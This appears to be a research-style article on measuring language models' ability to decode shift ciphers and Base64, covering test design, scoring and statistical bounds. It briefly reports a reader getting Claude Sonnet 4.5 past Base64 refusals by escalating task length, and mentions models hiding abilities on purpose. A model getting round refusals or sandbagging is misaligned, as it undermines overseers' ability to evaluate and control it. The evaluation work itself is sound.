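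The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons, perform most of this computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. So pre-training, together with whatever instruction tuning Llama received, can produce one general mechanism that serves several tasks, the kind the rule account requires.

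Decoding a shift cipher could use the same addition mechanism, since subtracting the key k gives the same letter as adding 26 − k. Most of Llama's mistakes on months came when the answer wrapped round the end of the year. Even on questions it got wrong, the transplants recovered the right sum in 63 percent of cases. Asked for the month 20 months after October, for example, the model computed 30 but failed to convert it to June. Chen and colleagues suspected a similar weakness with letters that wrap round the end of the alphabet.

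Yet Llama 3.1 8B, which has this adder, scored zero on shift ciphers in Gross and colleagues' test and below 1 percent across all 25 keys in Chen and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that dates in web text constantly pair months with their numbers, while the letter n is seldom paired with 14 or any other number. Another is that the model can process "August" as a whole word, while a cipher's letters are grouped into tokens and the answer must also be written in tokens. Feucht and colleagues did not test letters or backward steps such as "four months before July", and nobody appears to have traced a shift cipher through a pre-trained model in the same way.

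## How to test the ability and set bounds on it

Few researchers can look inside a commercial model, so most evidence about ciphers will keep coming from test scores. Many existing tests can't separate the rule, frequency and mixed accounts because they change two factors at once. For example, Musawi and Lu used four shifts, and the smallest, 3, is also the most familiar. A better test would include every combination of the factors, which statisticians call a crossed design.

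### A crossed test

Four keys are enough to separate the effects of frequency and difficulty: rot-1 (common and easy), rot-25 (rare and easy), ROT13 (common and hard) and rot-12 (rare and hard). If frequency matters, models will decode rot-1 more accurately than rot-25, and ROT13 more accurately than rot-12. If the number of steps matters, they will decode rot-1 and rot-25 more accurately than the other two.

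The remaining factors need two settings each:

| Factor | Settings | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext | Ordinary sentences, random letters | Nobody can guess random letters |
| Length | 20 letters, 80 letters | Small errors add up in longer messages |
| Direction | Decoding, encoding | Likely language can't help a model write ciphertext |
| Method | Direct, written-out | Shows what a model can do only with written steps |

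With the four keys, this makes 64 combinations. At 100 messages each, the test needs 6,400 prompts, about half as many as Prabhakar and colleagues used for one full run of a single prompt. To include a cipher that is absent from the web, a tester can also invent a random alphabet and print its 26 letter pairs in the prompt. As a control, the tester could write some of these messages by replacing each letter at random every time it appears, much as Fang and colleagues did with whole words. Such messages can't be decoded, so any success on them comes from guessing.

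Some differences between messages are harder to hold constant, such as the number of tokens in the ciphertext, which may affect accuracy. When McCoy and colleagues compared ROT13 with rot-2, they used a regression that included the number of characters, the number of tokens in the ciphertext and plaintext, and the probability of each. GPT-4 still did better on ROT13, both in decoding (p < 10⁻⁷) and in encoding (p < 0.01). GPT-3.5's encoding showed no significant difference, but it got only 2 percent of messages right in ROT13 and none in rot-2, so its scores were too low to show one. Scores near 100 percent can also hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues needed unlikely messages to find an effect of frequency in o1.

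### ROT13 against rot-12

The test mainly compares ROT13 and rot-12 on two kinds of message. The two ciphers should be about equally hard because their shifts differ by only one place, but ROT13 appears about 100 times as often. The table gives the percentage of 20-letter messages that a model would decode exactly under each account if the prompt stated the key and the model answered directly. These percentages are based on invented per-letter accuracies.

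| Account | ROT13, sentences | Rot-12, sentences | ROT13, random letters | Rot-12, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule with 2% errors per letter | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Frequency | 54 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Mixed | 82 | 60 | 67 | 36 |

In the frequency row, the model decodes 97 percent of letters correctly in ROT13 sentences, where likely wording helps it guess, and 90 percent in random ROT13 letters. It has learned nothing about ROT12. In the mixed row, it decodes 98 percent of random letters correctly in ROT13 and 95 percent in ROT12. In sentences, likely wording lets it correct half of its errors.

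High scores in all four columns would show that the model has a working procedure for at least these two keys, but not where it learned it. High scores on both kinds of ROT13 message and zero on rot-12 would point to a stored ROT13 table. A model that did well on sentences in both keys but failed on random letters would be extracting some information from the ciphertext and guessing the rest.

The last column is the most informative, but a zero in it wouldn't prove the frequency account. A model that shifted 80 percent of letters correctly would decode a 20-letter message without error only about once in 90 attempts. The tester would have to score individual letters, since a model with no grasp of rot-12 would get only about one random letter in 26 right.

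The test also needs enough messages to detect the gap the mixed account predicts, between 82 and 60 percent. With 25 messages per column, that gap is less than twice its standard error, so random variation could easily hide it. With 100, the gap is about three and a half times the standard error.

The other factors help when these four columns don't settle the answer. If a model decodes 67 percent of random 20-letter messages and its errors are independent, it should decode about 20 percent of the 80-letter ones. A much lower score would mean that its error rate rises as the message goes on. If it decodes rot-12 sentences better than it encodes them, but does equally well in both directions on random letters, the difference is probably because the decoded sentences are likely text. If it fails on random rot-12 letters when answering directly but succeeds when it writes out the steps, it has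 learned the shift but can't apply it directly.

Direction matters in rot-12 but not in ROT13, so the tester should also count how many wrong rot-12 answers shift the text 12 places in the wrong direction. Adding rot-14, which is the same as shifting 12 places backward, would show whether the model scores low on rare keys in general or only on rot-12.

### Three ways to score an answer

Suppose the correct plaintext is "meet me at the dock", which has 19 characters including spaces. One model answers "meet me at the door" and another "neet me at thf dock". Exact match counts both as failures. Both have an edit distance of 2, so both have an error per character (edit distance divided by plaintext length) of 11 percent. But the first answer looks like a guess, and the second looks like a shift that was off by one place on two letters. Scores of this kind can't distinguish them, so the tester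 also has to check whether the wrong letters form likely words.

Comparing the strings position by position is a poor substitute for edit distance. If a model writes "mriner" for "mariner", it has dropped one letter, but six of the seven positions no longer match.

The choice of score can change whether the same answers show that a model can decode a cipher. When GPT-4o could choose the form of its answer, it got 16 to 20 percent of Musawi and Lu's nonsense messages exactly right at shifts 3, 6 and 9, but it got the first letter right 94 to 98 percent of the time and the third letter 72 to 76 percent of the time. The choice of score can also change whether a model seems better at decoding English or nonsense, as it did for GPT-4o's direct answers at shift 9.

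Exact match is the right score for showing that an ability exists, because a model won't get 20 random letters right by chance. Error per character is better for comparing messages of different lengths and for detecting partial skill. It needs a baseline, because two unrelated English sentences share some letters in the same places. A tester can get one by scoring each answer against the plaintext of a different message. A similarity threshold, such as the 0.95 in *Base64Bench*, falls between the two, and any conclusion from it should hold at other thresholds too.

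### What successes and failures prove

There are about 2 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 letters, so a model that exactly decodes a newly generated one has some ability to decode that cipher, even if it later fails on others. One success is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. If it succeeds once in 50 attempts, its true success rate could be from about 0.05 to 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

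Failures give weaker information. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time is:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)     (roughly 3/n when n is large)
```

For 50 failures, p is 5.8 percent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to safety tests, where no harmful answers to 520 prompts still allows a true rate of 0.57 percent. For ciphers, it is also possible to work out how accurate the model could be on each character, assuming independent errors:

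| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate | Highest accuracy per character, 20-character messages | Highest accuracy per character, 130-character messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99.7% | 99.96% |
| 25 | 11% | 90% | 98.3% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 87% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 84% | 97.3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 77% | 96.1% |

A model could therefore fail on 50 strings of 130 characters while converting nearly 98 percent of characters correctly. Failures on short random messages put a much tighter limit on what the model can do, while a single failure puts almost no limit on it. The messages also have to differ, because a model that always picks its most probable token will normally repeat the same mistake if it gets the same prompt 50 times.

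Even a tight bound applies only to the prompt and settings of the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that omits how testers tried to elicit the capability is only a claim about one test configuration. GPT-4's scores on shift ciphers, for example, depended heavily on whether it wrote out each letter. GPT-5.1's failure on encrypted foreign languages is a somewhat stronger result because Bafna and colleagues gave it explicit step-by-step instructions, but it still concerns one model and one way of prompting.

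*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues more generally that behaviour alone can show that a system draws a distinction but not that it lacks one, because a system that can tell two inputs apart can always answer as if it couldn't. Mahran is mainly concerned with models that hide abilities on purpose. With ciphers, an ability that doesn't show up in tests can usually be explained more simply by nobody having found the right prompt.

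Showing that a model can do something requires a different test from measuring how often it succeeds. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that only measuring average performance requires large samples. To find the best a model can do, a tester might try 20 prompts on a few messages each. But the top prompt may have done well partly by luck, so the tester should measure its success rate on new messages.

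### Refusals, hidden reasoning and tools

A model may refuse to decode a message it could read. Barton-Cooper changed the openings of the fake access keys in Base64Bench to make them look less real, but refusals and safety filters still kept three Claude models out of the benchmark. A reader later got one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write Base64 by starting with very small tasks and gradually making them longer, though the result contained errors.

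Counting refusals as failures underestimates the ability. Leaving them out can distort the estimate in either direction, because models may refuse some kinds of message more than others. If a model decodes 20 of 50 messages and refuses 10, it scores 40 percent on all messages and 50 percent on those it answered. It could have scored 60 percent if it had decoded every message it refused. A careful tester reports all three figures.

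Hidden reasoning lets a model write out its decoding steps without the tester's knowledge, even when the test is meant to measure direct decoding. In some models, such as GPT-5, the tester can't switch it off completely but can check the number of billed tokens. If a 20-letter answer used 400 tokens, the model didn't decode the message directly. A tight limit on reply length also helps, and with an open model the tester can see every token.

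Tools are an even bigger problem, because a program of one or two lines decodes any shift cipher or Base64 string perfectly. A chatbot that can run code will therefore score 100 percent at every key, on random letters and at any length, as the exact rule account predicts. The test should connect directly to the model with all tools switched off. Perfect answers to random strings of several thousand characters would be a reason to check whether a tool was still running.

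### When the key is unknown

If the prompt doesn't give the key, some messages are too short for anyone to decode. The ciphertext "fkhhu" is "cheer" in rot-3, but it is also "jolly" in rot-22. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out roughly how much ciphertext it takes before only one sensible reading remains. He called this length the unicity distance:

```
unicity distance = key entropy / redundancy per letter
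```

The key entropy is the number of bits needed to specify the key, which is log₂ of the number of keys if all are equally likely. Redundancy measures how predictable the language is. A random letter carries log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits, while a letter of English text carries about 1.5, so the redundancy is about 3.2 bits per letter.

For a shift cipher with 25 keys, the key entropy is 4.6 bits and the unicity distance is about 1.5 letters. For a cipher that can rearrange the alphabet in any way, the key entropy is 88.4 bits and the unicity distance is 28 letters. These distances are averages, so a longer string can still be ambiguous. For example, "fkhhu" has five letters but decodes to both "cheer" and "jolly" under different shifts. The distances also assume that English carries 1.5 bits per letter, which describes running text, and a single word is less predictable than that.

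*An Extension of the Shannon Theory Approach to Cryptography* (Hellman, 1977) calculates how many wrong keys would still give a sensible message. For a cipher that rearranges the alphabet, the average is about 20 million keys at 20 letters and a trillionth of a key at 40. Systems trained to break these ciphers show a similar threshold. In *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (2020), one network got 20.6 percent of symbols wrong in 16-letter messages, 1.4 percent at 32 letters and 0.02 percent at 128. It can do fairly well at 16 letters because many of the wrong keys differ only in letters that don't appear in the message, so they give the same plaintext, and because it can choose the likeliest reading.

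Predicting text can teach a network to exploit this redundancy without a separate codebreaking method. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (2023) describes models that give characters no fixed identity, so they process ordinary text and its substitution cipher in the same way. When the researchers trained a small second network to identify the letter behind each symbol, it recovered the cipher key with high accuracy.

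Unicity distance also helps to judge whether a solution is genuine. *Unicity Distance of the Zodiac-340 Cipher* (von zur Gathen, 2022) puts the distance for that cipher between 80 and 152 symbols. The message has 340 symbols, which supports the solution that three codebreakers found in 2020. A 15-letter substitution cipher is too short to justify the same confidence in a model's fluent reading.

By this formula, random letters have an infinite unicity distance because they have no redundancy, so every key gives an equally plausible message. The crossed test must therefore state the key when it uses random letters, and use real language when the model has to find the key.

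Unicity distance assumes a solver with unlimited computing power. A few dozen letters of encrypted English contain enough information to determine a 128-bit AES key, but a computer that tried a trillion keys per second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find it. A message can therefore be unsolvable because it is too short to determine the key or because the search would take too long. Both limits apply to every model with any prompt, unlike a bound based on failed attempts.

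### Isolating pre-training

To find out how much of the ability comes from pre-training, researchers need models whose earlier training stages are public. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models, lists several such models. For OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, the developers released the base model and a version after each stage of post-training. OLMo 3 7B is especially useful because one of its versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without instruction tuning. Running the crossed test on each version would show which stage changes the scores on rare keys.

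A page of solved examples that ends with an unsolved one is a suitable prompt for a base model. This format may favour base models over instruction-tuned ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) that instruction-tuned models follow a bare list of examples less closely. Given two examples, the base model Pythia-12B answered in 37 of 40 non-Latin writing systems, but an instruction-tuned version answered in only 29.

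Fine-tuning a base model on a few decoding examples may add the ability it is supposed to reveal. Gröger and colleagues tested this on checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save during training. After 9 billion tokens, OLMo 2 7B could answer in 16 of 42 writing systems when shown two examples, and in 40 or 41 after light fine-tuning. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods gave similar results. The early gap probably reflects ability that fine-tuning added.

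They also trained models on a letter cipher with an arbitrary key, which pre-training couldn't have taught. Adding a single fixed set of numbers to each layer was enough to store the key. Since such a small change can teach a new letter table, anyone who fine-tunes on one key should also test the model on others. If training on rot-5 also improves decoding of rot-12, the model has probably learned something more general than a table.

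When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for the exact strings in a test. For example, "hello" is "uryyb" in ROT13 and "tqxxa" in rot-12. Researchers could count how often each string appears, and on how many pages the plaintext appears nearby, then check whether accuracy rises with the counts. Gröger and colleagues ran a similar search, though not for ciphers, on Dolma, a public text collection that they describe as OLMo 2's training data. They found 58 percent of the two-token sequences in their models' answers there, but only 5 percent of the ten-token sequences. If a ciphertext is missing from the training data, the model can't have memorised it whole, but it could still have learned the letter table from other messages.

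The most direct evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without cipher text. Researchers have done this for other abilities. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) removes all sentences with a particular grammatical construction from the training text and tests whether the model can still handle it. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) did something similar for translation, using small models and the training text of Google's PaLM. Only 0.5 percent of the text consisted of examples with translated sentence pairs, but removing them had an outsized effect on the translations of a model with 1 billion weights.

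Removing cipher text would be hard because ROT13 appears in messages, tables, explanations and code. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) shows the danger of removing too little, using facts filtered out of a model's Persian training text. When the study removed only sentences that contained both halves of a fact, the model scored 30.1 percent on one measure. When it removed every sentence that mentioned the subject, the model scored 24.4 percent, close to the English base model's 24.1. Removing a similar amount of text at random made little difference, so the loss of the facts explained the drop. A cipher experiment would also need a random-removal control, and should compare removing only the paired examples with removing every mention of the cipher.

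Adding cipher text may be easier and would test the central disagreement more directly. Researchers could add pages of rot-17 to the training data and then test the model on rot-16, rot-17 and rot-18. Only rot-17 should improve if the model learns each key separately, but all three should improve if it learns a general shift rule. The timing of the added pages matters. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that saw translated texts at the start of pre-training learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once those texts ran out, which a single test at the end would have missed.

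Nobody appears to have published an experiment that adds cipher text to a web corpus, or removes it, then trains a model and measures decoding. The closest work is *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, which trained networks from scratch on ciphers alone. Cost is one obstacle, because the experiment may need a large model. Even models with 8 billion weights barely handle Base64 and do poorly on shift ciphers. If a 1-billion-weight model failed both with and without the added pages, the result would show nothing about larger models. Testing a model that small on short random messages and measuring its error per character would give the best chance of detecting a difference.
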